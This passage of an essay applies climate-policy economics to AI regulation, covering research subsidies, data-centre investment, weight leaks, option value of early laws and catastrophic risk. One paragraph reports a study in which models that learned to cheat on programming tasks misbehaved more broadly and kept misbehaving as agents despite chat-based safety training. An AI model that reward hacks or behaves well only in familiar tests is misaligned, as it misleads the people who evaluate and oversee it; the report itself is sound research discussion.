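Lifland and the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how quickly safety research can succeed, which Gan's regulator would have to know before promising anything. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in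 2027, which would leave little time to learn how quickly safety research can succeed.

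## Can early policy redirect AI research as it redirected energy research?

A government might be able to influence what kind of AI gets developed even if it can't control how fast AI advances. In the 2012 climate model, a temporary subsidy moved researchers to clean energy, and they stayed there once clean technology had caught up. If AI research also builds on past research, a modest early push towards safer or more worker-friendly systems might avoid a costly correction later.

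Acemoglu has argued for such a push since 2021. In an essay excerpted in MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken*, he wrote that researchers and companies all follow whichever approach to AI is ahead, even if another is more productive, and that switching then becomes very difficult. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) proposed that governments fund research on AI that complements workers and stop taxing labour more heavily than software. Blanding reports in *Worker Meet Machine* that Acemoglu also wants the US government to subsidise this research, as it once helped renewable energy get started.

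In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of such steering first grow, then shrink beyond a certain point, and redistributing income becomes the better policy. In his summary of the work for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek therefore presents steering partly as a way to gain time to build new institutions.

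A similar proposal for safety is differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection exists before people need it.

### Is safe AI a separate product?

In the climate model, clean and dirty energy are separate products that do the same job. Gans gives the similar example of freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments made companies switch to a costlier substitute, and their rules also encouraged research to improve that substitute.

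Some choices about AI are also between substitutes, such as when a hospital can buy either a system that advises its doctors or one that does part of their work. But the safety of a frontier model is mostly a property of the model itself. Alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend, is more like the scrubber on a coal plant than the solar panels a utility might buy instead of the plant, because nobody buys alignment instead of a capable model. In the 2012 economic model, research on technologies like scrubbers needed a permanent subsidy.

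Safety and capability may even be complements, in which case researchers would turn to whichever lags, even without a subsidy. This could happen with AI if customers refuse to buy unreliable models, since companies would then pay for research on reliability. Companies are much less likely to pay for research on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers.

Worker-friendly AI is not really a separate product either. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call it "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use existing and new technologies.

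### Would buyers switch?

The climate subsidy can end once clean energy is cheaper, because buyers then prefer it, but employers may not prefer worker-friendly AI even when it is more productive. Suppose one tool automates a task, raising a factory's output by $100,000 a year and letting the owner cut the annual wage bill by $30,000. A second tool helps the existing workers and raises output by $120,000 a year. The second creates more value, but the owner gains $130,000 from the first and at most $120,000 from the second. A subsidy has to cover the difference for as long as the wage savings are available.

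Some evidence supports this motive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

The government has more influence where it is the buyer. It covers 43% of US health care spending and 92% of school spending, so it could ask for tools that support nurses and teachers. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and the share that had them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that public money can speed up the adoption of an existing technology, but weaker evidence that it can change what companies invent.

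### Which projects would qualify?

Aghion and colleagues could test the climate model on carmakers because patents on electric motors are easy to tell apart from patents on petrol engines. AI projects are harder to classify. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks, with Flex, the app Amazon uses to direct and monitor delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and attribute the difference to intention. They also can't say whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

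An AI tool's effect on workers sometimes depends on how they use it after it is sold. The US patent office gave its examiners an AI tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the one under review. The tool makes the examiners' expertise more valuable if they use the time saved to make deeper comparisons, but it may only save labour if they just process the same applications faster. An official deciding in advance whether to subsidise the tool could not know which would happen.

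Equal taxes on hiring people and buying software would change the incentives for every project without anyone having to label the projects. They would do little for safety, though, because a system that employs many people can still be dangerous.

### A safety subsidy that misses its aim

Safety research can also make AI more useful, which complicates a subsidy even if officials classify projects correctly. Suppose a company's AI agent performs 1,000 tasks a day and causes an accident in 2% of them. The government can fund a training method that halves the accident rate or a monitor that cuts it by a quarter. The training method also makes the agent more useful, and customers triple their use of it. Accidents would then rise from 20 a day to 30, while the monitor would reduce them to 15 if use stayed the same.

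| | Accident rate | Tasks a day | Accidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Training method | 1% | 3,000 | 30 |
| Monitor | 1.5% | 1,000 | 15 |

A subsidy that rewards lower accident rates goes to the training method, but the method also triples sales, so the total number of accidents rises by half. The company would probably have paid for the method anyway to get those sales, so the subsidy may also buy nothing extra. The monitor, which the company has little reason to fund, gets no money.

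The extra tasks have benefits, so more accidents don't always leave society worse off. If each task is worth $1, the training method is worse than no project only if an accident costs more than $200. The subsidy is at worst wasteful when errors are minor, but it can do harm when accidents are rare and very costly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has a similar history. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, developed an influential version in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. The method made models better behaved, but it also increased demand for them by helping to make ChatGPT a commercial success.

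Donald found that advances in clean technology are used in dirty technology and vice versa, which makes any technological lead fade eventually. If results from safety research quickly improve capabilities as well, that is an extreme case of the same effect, and an early subsidy can't give safety the lasting advantage that it gives clean energy in the 2012 model.

### When nobody knows which path is harmful

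The climate model assumes that everyone knows which technology is dirty. Gans drops this assumption in a two-period model of competing research paths. Each path has the same initial chance of being harmful, and people find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it.

Suppose each research success adds 10 to a technology's value, and a harmful technology does damage of 15 regardless of how many successes it has had. The harmful technology is not worth using after one success (10 − 15 = −5) but is worth using after two (20 − 15 = 5).

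Suppose the leading technology has had one success and has proved harmful, while the alternative has had none. One success would make the alternative worth 10 minus its expected damage. If the alternative is 20% likely to be harmful, it would be worth 7, which is more than 5, so most researchers should switch to it. If it is 40% likely to be harmful, it would be worth only 4, and most researchers should keep improving the technology already known to be harmful. Gans calls this doubling down, and in this example it is right whenever the alternative is more than one-third likely to be harmful.

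To direct research well, a regulator must therefore know how much damage the leading technology does, how far research can improve it, and how likely the alternative is to be just as bad. The last is especially hard to know when nobody has used the alternative.

Doubling down makes sense only because the damage stays at 15 while the benefits grow. If the damage were 25, the improved technology would still not be worth using, and Gans finds that the case for a ban becomes stronger. The argument also fails if damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, because research then can't make the benefits outgrow the damage. Proportional damage seems the more natural assumption for frontier AI, because the same abilities that make a model useful can make it dangerous.

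Gans also compares policies for a technology that has already proved harmful. Banning research is the worst, because people keep using the existing harmful version. Banning use is better, taxing use is at least as good as banning it, and making users and developers liable for actual damage is at least as good as the tax.

The tax can push users towards the worse technology if it applies only to proven harm. Suppose the leading technology has improved until it is worth 20 and does damage of 15, while the alternative is worth 10 and has a 40% chance of doing the same damage. For a user whom both suit equally well, a tax of 15 makes the leader worth 5, against 10 for the untaxed alternative. After expected damage, the alternative is worth only 4 to society, so this user makes the worse choice. The best tax on the leader in this case is 7.5, half the damage it does. Liability reduces the problem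 because users of the alternative also expect to pay if it proves harmful. Even if their liability is capped at what the technology earns, they value it at 6 instead of 10.

In Gans's main case, intervening before anyone knows of any harm does worse than waiting. A technology with a benefit of 10 and a 40% chance of doing damage of 15 is still worth 4 on average, and using it reveals whether it is harmful. A ban would give up that expected gain and the information. But Gans assumes that users and researchers can change paths freely between periods, which removes much of the lock-in that the case for early policy depends on. If laboratory research can reveal harm before anyone uses the technology, Gans does find a reason for precaution, and for putting research on possible harms first.

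The model does support part of Acemoglu's argument. Even when neither path is harmful, too many researchers join the leading one, because each looks at the average return there and ignores how little one more researcher adds. The model also covers only two periods, so it leaves out most of what a subsidy could achieve over several decades.

### Does early safety research last?

Safety research is still a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. The compute used for safety research is harder to trace, and promises are a poor guide to how much is used. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a four-year project on controlling AI much smarter than people, but it dissolved the project's team within a year.

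Public money alone would not change the balance much. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, but most of the people a subsidy would have to redirect already work for companies. Industry hired nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

How well early work keeps its value depends on the kind of work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has lasted through several generations of models, though particular ways of applying it have lasted less well. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models at Anthropic that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved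 when they worked as agents. More varied training helped. The experiment tested a new kind of use, not a later model, but the gap matters in practice because companies have since moved from chatbots to agents.

How much to spend on safety research early depends heavily on how quickly the work becomes obsolete. If each new generation of models makes half of earlier safety work useless, only 3% of its value remains after five generations, compared with 59% if each makes a tenth useless. When work becomes obsolete quickly, it is better to save much of the money until the dangerous models are closer and researchers can study them directly.

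The argument for spending early is that money can't create experienced researchers at once. The field doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate it would take ten years to reach 6,000 people. More money would presumably have made it grow faster, and Anthropic's transfer of staff to alignment and similar work in 2026 suggests that companies can move people quickly when they want to. AI systems may also do much of the research. But someone still has to judge whether their results are right, and a field that began only when the danger was obvious would have few people with practice at judging them.

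Early money therefore looks best spent on training people and on general methods for testing models, and worst spent on fixing one model's weaknesses. Money spent on training and general methods would also be easier to recover if the danger proved small, since people who can find out why an AI system fails would still be useful to anyone who wants it to work.

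## What AI investment, release and regulation leave behind

Far more of the money in AI goes into chips, buildings and electricity than into safety research. Developing and releasing AI also leaves behind things that cost almost nothing to keep, such as copies of a published model, and restricting AI has lasting consequences too.

### Data centres and power plants

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In seven years at that rate, they would spend about as much as Tong and colleagues estimated all the world's carbon-emitting power plants and factories were worth.

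But AI equipment loses its value much sooner. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose a $100 investment has the same mix and the buildings last 30 years. The table shows how much the owner would still have to recover if it stopped, at the 5% rate used earlier for the coal plant.

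| Years in use | Coal plant | Data centre, if nobody replaces the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $97 | $68 |
| 6 | $94 | $31 |
| 10 | $90 | $28 |

The assumed six-year life is disputed. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) cites the investor Michael Burry, who estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation on their equipment by about $176 billion in total from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026) doubts in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that the assumed lives are unreasonable. Amazon has shortened its assumption from six years to five, according to 李 in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*.

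The chips can run for longer than that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft retired three older types from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, and that a research cluster had to replace fewer than 1% of its newer chips a year. Those ages are counted from each type's launch, so many of the individual chips were probably younger. Zeoli also argues that a chip earns most of its money early on. If so, stopping after a few years would forfeit less income. Burry's criticism is bad news for shareholders, but it implies that changing course later would waste less.

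However, while a company is growing, much of its fleet is new. A company that buys the same number of six-year chips every year still has about 58% of their cost on its books just after each purchase. If its purchases instead grow by 80% a year, close to the recent rate for the four companies, the share is 82%. Short chip lives therefore make stopping cheap only for a company whose purchases have already slowed.

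A limit on training would strand less equipment than an order to close data centres, because many chips that train new models can also run existing ones for customers. However, a glut of spare chips would reduce the income from each one.

The electricity supply lasts longest. A power plant may last 40 years, compared with six for a chip, and grid connections can last for decades too. In *Powering AI*, Sautner, Heiss and Schmid (2026) used the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment and found that investment in power plants rose substantially more in regions with data centres than in those without. Most of the newly announced capacity, some of which may never be built, was renewable power and batteries rather than gas. Other customers could use the electricity if demand from AI fell, but a gas plant would also commit its region to decades of emissions.

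### Long contracts for short-lived chips

Companies have also committed to future spending. By the end of September, Google's parent Alphabet had committed $924 billion to future purchases and another $152 billion to other obligations, including leases that had not started. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it to data centre leases that run for up to 30 years, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026).

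Meta's lease on its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows that a contract can be less flexible than it seems. Investors lent about $27 billion to build the centre, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). The lease lasts only four years from 2029, with options to extend it to 20, but if Meta leaves early, it has to compensate the bondholders for their losses.

Debt affects who loses money if AI companies stop and how hard they resist stopping, but not how many chips and buildings go to waste. Free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70% in a year across the four companies, to $62 billion, and three of them had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. A company in that position needs revenue soon to pay for what it has promised. The industry is also spending on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg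 Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Short-lived chips reduce what society loses by changing course, but debt and contracts give companies, like the owner of a ten-year-old coal plant, a strong reason to fight the change.

In *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition*, the climate economists Bauer and Wagner compare the AI build-out to the move to clean energy. They argue that both require trillions of dollars upfront for later benefits. Both also threaten jobs, with AI mainly affecting office work and clean energy affecting manual work, starting in fossil fuels. The United States leads in chip design and China in green technology, and each protects its own industry where it is behind. Bauer and Wagner call both changes "all but inevitable" and want governments to guide them,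 for instance by retraining workers and reforming permits.

The comparison works well for financing and jobs. But it treats AI investment like abatement, as spending that brings a benefit. Someone worried about catastrophe would compare AI investment to building coal plants, since it may itself create the danger. Treating AI as inevitable also rules out waiting, so the comparison can't give any weight to the option value of waiting.

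### Copies, know-how and dependence

A data centre loses value every year, but a copy of a model's weights does not wear out. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on private computers.

The LLaMA leak mattered less over time because the model was soon outdated. The permanence of a leak or release is a greater problem if a model gives many people a dangerous ability before anyone has a defence against it. Faster computers then make the copies cheaper to run. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights is therefore a separate, irreversible step, which a developer can postpone while it learns from how customers use the model.

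Know-how spreads even when companies try to keep it secret. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024 without publishing the full method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a paper on how to train it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that the final training run for the model underneath R1 apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. No government could have made other researchers forget the method once they had read the paper.

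Dependence is easier to reverse, but reversing it can take time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Those users could switch to a newer model, but a bank that had dismissed the staff who used to do the work would find it much harder to stop using AI altogether. Acemoglu and Lensman's model allows for this kind of trap.

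### What restraint leaves behind

A pause in AI development is easier to undo than most emissions abatement, which is largely a sunk cost. An AI company that pauses for a year keeps its chips and its researchers' knowledge, and it can resume whenever it likes. Chips age, so leaving $60 billion of servers with a six-year life idle for a year would waste about $10 billion, but a company that stops only training can keep using them to serve customers. Society therefore loses mostly time in a pause.

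When regulation delays a useful technology, some people lose its benefits permanently. In January 2018 General Motors asked US regulators to exempt a self-driving car from rules written for human drivers. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comments, and GM withdrew the request in 2020 before the regulator had made a decision, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation. Someone too frail to drive in 2020 may not live to benefit from a later approval. It is hard to tell how much harm the delay did, because California suspended the permits of GM's self-driving subsidiary in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

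A country that holds back may also lose a lead that it can't easily regain. Bell Labs built the modern solar cell in the United States, but China is now far ahead in solar power. President Biden's subsidies for domestic manufacturing did not close the gap, and Bauer and Wagner attribute this partly to later policy reversals. The case suggests that leads are hard to recover, but it is weaker evidence that caution loses them, because America did not lose its solar lead through a safety pause.

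Rules can also remain in place after the reason for them has gone. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, but Winter and Bullock point out that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They see a similar risk in SB 1047, a 2024 California AI bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill. If he had signed it, DeepSeek's low costs would have undermined the threshold within months, and changing it would have required a new law.

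### Option value for and against early AI laws

Economists and lawyers have used option value to argue both for early AI laws and against them. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) treats a regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Gibson and Tang think standard cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. They therefore recommend leaning towards caution, while monitoring each rule and reopening it when new evidence arrives.

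*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same theory. Regulators have the option to act later, and they give it up by passing a law now. Rinehart argues that waiting is fairly safe because the US government already has tools such as consumer protection law and product recalls, along with more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. ICLE likewise wants regulators to learn from how people use AI before imposing "irreversible regulatory costs".

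The two sides disagree about whether governments can revoke a bad rule and whether they can repair the harm once they have seen it. The two-period rule can separate these questions. Suppose an early law costs 20 and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case waiting would cause damage of 200. Each cell gives the expected regret of waiting, then that of legislating early.

| | None of the law's cost is recoverable | Half of it is recoverable |
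|---|---|---|
| None of the harm is repairable | 40 against 16: legislate | 40 against 8: legislate |
| 90% of the harm is repairable | 4 against 16: wait | 4 against 8: wait |

When the possible damage is this large, the decision depends only on whether the harm can be repaired. Rinehart's claim that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention" therefore assumes that someone can still stop the harm after detecting it. That is plausible for a faulty product that a company can recall, but not for published weights or a loss of control over AI. Gibson and Tang's caution likewise depends on the harm being nearly existential.

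How easily a government can revoke the law matters more when the harm is smaller. If the damage is 50 and nobody can repair it, the regret of waiting falls to 10. Society should then wait if none of the law's cost is recoverable (10 against 16) but legislate if half of it is (10 against 8). If half the damage is repairable, society should wait in both cases. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for laws like Colorado's, which is meant to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending, because courts can compensate at least some victims. Colorado also postponed its law before it took effect, so AI rules are not always hard to change.

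A decision to wait can also become entrenched. ICLE's model for AI policy is a 2004 law that barred most federal safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights until the industry had more experience. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2028. ICLE credits the law with helping a new industry grow. The law's history also shows that an industry that has grown up without rules may persuade lawmakers to keep waiting.

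Winter and Bullock propose avoiding restrictive rules for now while spending heavily on the government's ability to regulate later. They want companies to report on their models, the law to protect employees who reveal dangers, and the government to do more testing. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may be too late. Winter and Bullock think this spending would be worthwhile even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it.

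Winter and Bullock's proposal could make waiting safer, because a prepared government can repair more of the harm. It costs taxpayers money but, in their view, hardly slows innovation. It would not help much if no clear warning came before the catastrophe, and they accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough.

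## Where the climate comparison fails for advanced AI

Climate policy experts have begun to apply the field's lessons to AI. In Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, Raimi (2026) calls AI "climate change on steroids". Raimi thinks Weitzman's argument that a small chance of catastrophe justifies a strong response also applies to AI, because AI too could threaten the whole world irreversibly. Some of Raimi's other lessons come from energy projects. Communities accept a wind farm or an oil field more readily if it brings them money, and several US states save part of their oil revenue in permanent funds, as the federal government could do with taxes on AI. Those lessons are useful even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

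*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper subtitled "From Climate to AI", recommends rules that regulators review and update regularly. Little is known about new technologies at first, they keep changing, they may bring extreme harm or benefit, and regulating them provokes reactions such as evasion or a backlash.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, suggests that arguments about the date and definition of AGI may repeat a mistake made with the 1.5°C limit. Campaigners used the limit to hold governments to account, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge, a view the science had never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that the cause was not lost.

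Under the two-period rule, acting early is better when p(1−s)d > (1−p)(1−r)K. For AI, acting early means restricting development, and waiting means letting it continue while people learn more. AI differs from climate change in five ways that affect the terms of this rule. Some of these differences favour caution and some favour speed, while one, the lack of a unit for measuring danger, mainly makes the calculation unreliable.

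### No agreed unit of danger

Climate policy has a measurable quantity to track, carbon dioxide. Weitzman (2011) points out in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that bubbles in Antarctic ice directly record its concentration over 800,000 years, and that it never exceeded 300 ppm before the industrial era. Scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but nobody can estimate how much danger a given AI model adds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that no benchmark or uncalibrated score can establish that AI has crossed an existential threshold.

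In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes counting compute, which cloud providers already log. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. A run using 100 units of compute would need 50 permits if evaluators considered the developer careful and set a multiplier of 0.5, but 200 if they set a multiplier of 2. The system therefore still depends on the evaluators' judgement of the danger. A fixed cap also becomes looser as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years the same cap allows training that would once have taken eight times as much.

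Christoph accepts that "Compute is not harm", but takes encouragement from the European Union's carbon market. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. However, those regulators were already capping the emissions that cause the harm, and only had to correct the limit. An AI regulator could set a strict limit on compute and still fail to limit harm.

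Taxes have the same problem. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on other people. They find electricity and water much easier to tax than this risk, because utilities already meter them. Even so, it is hard to say which electricity is for AI. The electricity that runs a search engine, for instance, also helps produce data that companies use to train models.

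p and d still have meaning in the rule, but nobody can say how much a smaller training run would reduce either. This matters more for deciding how strict to be than whether to act. Climate economists have a good unit and still disagree widely about d. A measured stock lets people check whether a policy is working, even though it doesn't settle how much to spend.

### When there is no second period

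A society that waits in the original rule suffers some damage, learns that the danger is real, repairs what it can and then pays K. After an existential catastrophe, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, humanity can't learn from the mistake and put better safeguards in place. The repairable share s is then zero, and nobody is left to pay K. If early spending is also unrecoverable, acting early is better when

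**pd > K**

This is the ordinary comparison between acting now and never acting. Waiting has no option value, as in Narain and Fisher's model of a climate catastrophe.

With the figures from the first example (p = 0.2, d = 50 and K = 20), the cost of waiting falls from 14 to 10 because society never pays K. But 50 is far too low a figure for extinction if acting early costs 20. If d is 1,000, waiting costs 200.

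Option value returns if society may get a warning. Let w be the chance that, if the danger is real, people find out in time to spend K and prevent all of the damage. Waiting then costs

p[wK + (1−w)d]

Waiting is better only if w is above about 92% when d is 1,000, and above 99% when d is 10,000. The greater the possible loss, the more certain society must be of getting a warning to justify relying on one.

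People would probably get some warning of certain AI dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones, such as a gradual loss of human influence or growing pollution from very fast economic growth. If harm accumulates, people can still respond later. In one model the paper discusses, people spend more on safety as they see the danger growing, and eventually reduce it. That might not happen if an advanced AI's values became fixed before anyone noticed the danger.

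People can also recover from some severe disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a catastrophe as existential only if humanity goes extinct or permanently loses the capacity to sustain civilisation or meaningful control over its future. The paper also points out that recoverability can be a misleading measure on its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a fifth of the possible catastrophes are unrecoverable, which gives a 2% chance of permanent loss. A policy then prevents most of the recoverable ones, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 3%, but half of those that remain are unrecoverable. The chance of permanent loss has fallen to 1.5%, even though a catastrophe, if one occurs, is now more likely to be unrecoverable. In the rule, s has fallen, but the product p(1−s) is what matters, and it has fallen too.

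### Months instead of decades

Raimi sees timing as the main difference. The greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear catastrophe within years. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* plots prediction-market forecasts for AGI on the same chart as possible dates for climate tipping points. It uses a window of 2037 to 2055 for the Atlantic's main system of currents, and marks that window as particularly speculative.

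A shorter timescale makes the discount rate less important. Damage a century away has very different present values at Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, but $1,000 of damage five years away is worth $933 today at Stern's rate and $765 at Nordhaus's. The two economists would therefore disagree much less about a near-term AI disaster, unless it also destroyed centuries of later benefits, because the discount rate would then affect the size of d.

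The shorter timescale also lowers s if governments respond slowly. DeepSeek took less time to match OpenAI's o1 than a US regulator took just to ask for comments on GM's self-driving car. If a dangerous ability spreads before governments can pass a law, society may be able to repair very little of the harm.

But a long warning helps only if people can still correct the problem. In Weitzman's example, carbon dioxide peaks at 800 ppm and all emissions then stop, but the concentration is still about 650 ppm a century later and 500 ppm after a thousand years. A company, by contrast, can switch off a model on its own servers in a day. AI harm may therefore be easier to stop than climate harm, even if it arrives faster, as long as someone has the authority to stop it and nobody else has a copy of the model.

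Governments can also decide in advance how to respond to certain evidence, which makes slow legislation less of a problem. Bostrom models this with safety tests before an AI system's full release. Developers release the system sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which works better than a fixed delay. But the model's tests are crude. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80%, so a few passes hardly distinguish them. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the results can change what decision-makers do.

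When AI develops quickly, it can make sense to wait briefly before passing a law, because a few months may bring a lot of new evidence. But if the harm could become permanent within those months, fast development is a reason for caution.

### When the danger comes from the benefit

A household that switches from coal to solar power still gets electricity. The carbon dioxide was an unwanted by-product, so K is mainly the extra cost of producing the same thing another way. In AI, the ability that makes a model useful may also make it dangerous, and safety is usually a property of the same system, so K also includes the benefits people give up. Those benefits might include a cure for cancer, which, as *Notes from the other existential risk* points out, nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would provide.

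These benefits can change the decision. Suppose the danger is 20% likely, the damage would be 200, and neither the damage nor the cost of restricting AI can be recovered. The left side of the rule is 40. If restricting AI costs 20, the right side is 16, so society should act early. If the restriction also forfeits benefits worth 40, K rises to 60 and the right side to 48, so society should wait.

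Some of the benefits lost to a delay are recoverable, because a cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone alive by then. But about 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might greatly reduce that number. People who die during a delay can't recover any of the benefit, so r is zero for them.

Substitutes may exist here too. If specialised medical AI could provide three-quarters of those benefits without the dangerous system, K would fall to 30 and the right side to 24, and society should again act early. Bostrom accepts that such medical progress could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths this quickly, because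 treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people worldwide.

The climate side of the contrast is also less clear than it looks, because fossil fuels had few good substitutes for most of their history, and solar power became one only after decades of research and subsidies. Whether people can separate AI's benefits from its dangers also depends partly on what they choose to develop. For now, though, this difference favours developing AI quickly, because giving up a capable model usually means giving up something people want.

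### A few developers and a technology that speeds itself up

Billions of people cause carbon emissions, but according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, only a handful of frontier AI companies and one or two dozen countries matter for advanced AI, at least for now. This could make K smaller, since governments have fewer companies to monitor and fewer countries to persuade. The Montreal Protocol is a hopeful precedent. Relatively few companies made ozone-destroying chemicals, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987, little more than two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

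One defector can matter much more in AI than in climate policy. If a country with 2% of the world's emissions refuses to cut them, the others can still cut the remaining 98%. If the danger from AI comes from each developer's own mistakes, the others can likewise avoid most of the risk by stopping. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total chance is about 40%. If nine of them stop, it falls to 5%. But if the technology is dangerous no matter who builds it, one remaining developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, and the others' restraint may only delay it.

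Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes an agreement that combines the voluntary commitments and regular updates of the Paris climate agreement with testing, limits and verification from nuclear agreements. It adds the nuclear measures because countries that distrust each other need evidence that their rivals are complying.

The number of developers may also grow. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, who think this would make it less feasible to control which systems people build. They want more work on adapting to advanced AI, which would raise s. Climate campaigners long regarded adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", but he had changed his mind by 2008.

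AI's ability to speed up its own development makes the second period shorter and less predictable. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the following one by 30%. If lawmakers began work on a law when that first generation appeared and took two years to pass it, five more generations would have appeared by then, compared with two at a constant pace. The estimates of p, s and K behind the law would probably be out of date.

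Climate change has feedbacks as well, such as carbon released by thawing permafrost. Weitzman's most extreme example, the release of methane from the seabed, would probably take centuries. AI development still depends on chips and electricity, which may slow any acceleration, and AI may speed up safety research too. But if safety research doesn't keep up, acceleration is a reason to act before it starts.

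### Enormous losses on both sides

If one possible loss is large enough, it may seem unnecessary to work out the other terms. Weitzman compares the choice to fire insurance. If two equally credible advisers disagree about whether you need to insure your house against a total loss, it makes more sense to buy the insurance than to toss a coin, because being uninsured in a fire would cost far more than an unnecessary premium.

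The argument is persuasive for insurance because the premium is small and paying it can't cause the loss being insured against. Weitzman knew that some remedies for climate change don't meet these conditions. When he presented the dismal theorem, he asked how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of proposed solutions such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and whether taking such a strong precautionary principle too literally would "freeze all progress."

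Restricting AI could also be disastrous. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, or that governments could build a totalitarian system to enforce it. Humanity might also succumb to another danger that advanced AI would have helped it avoid.

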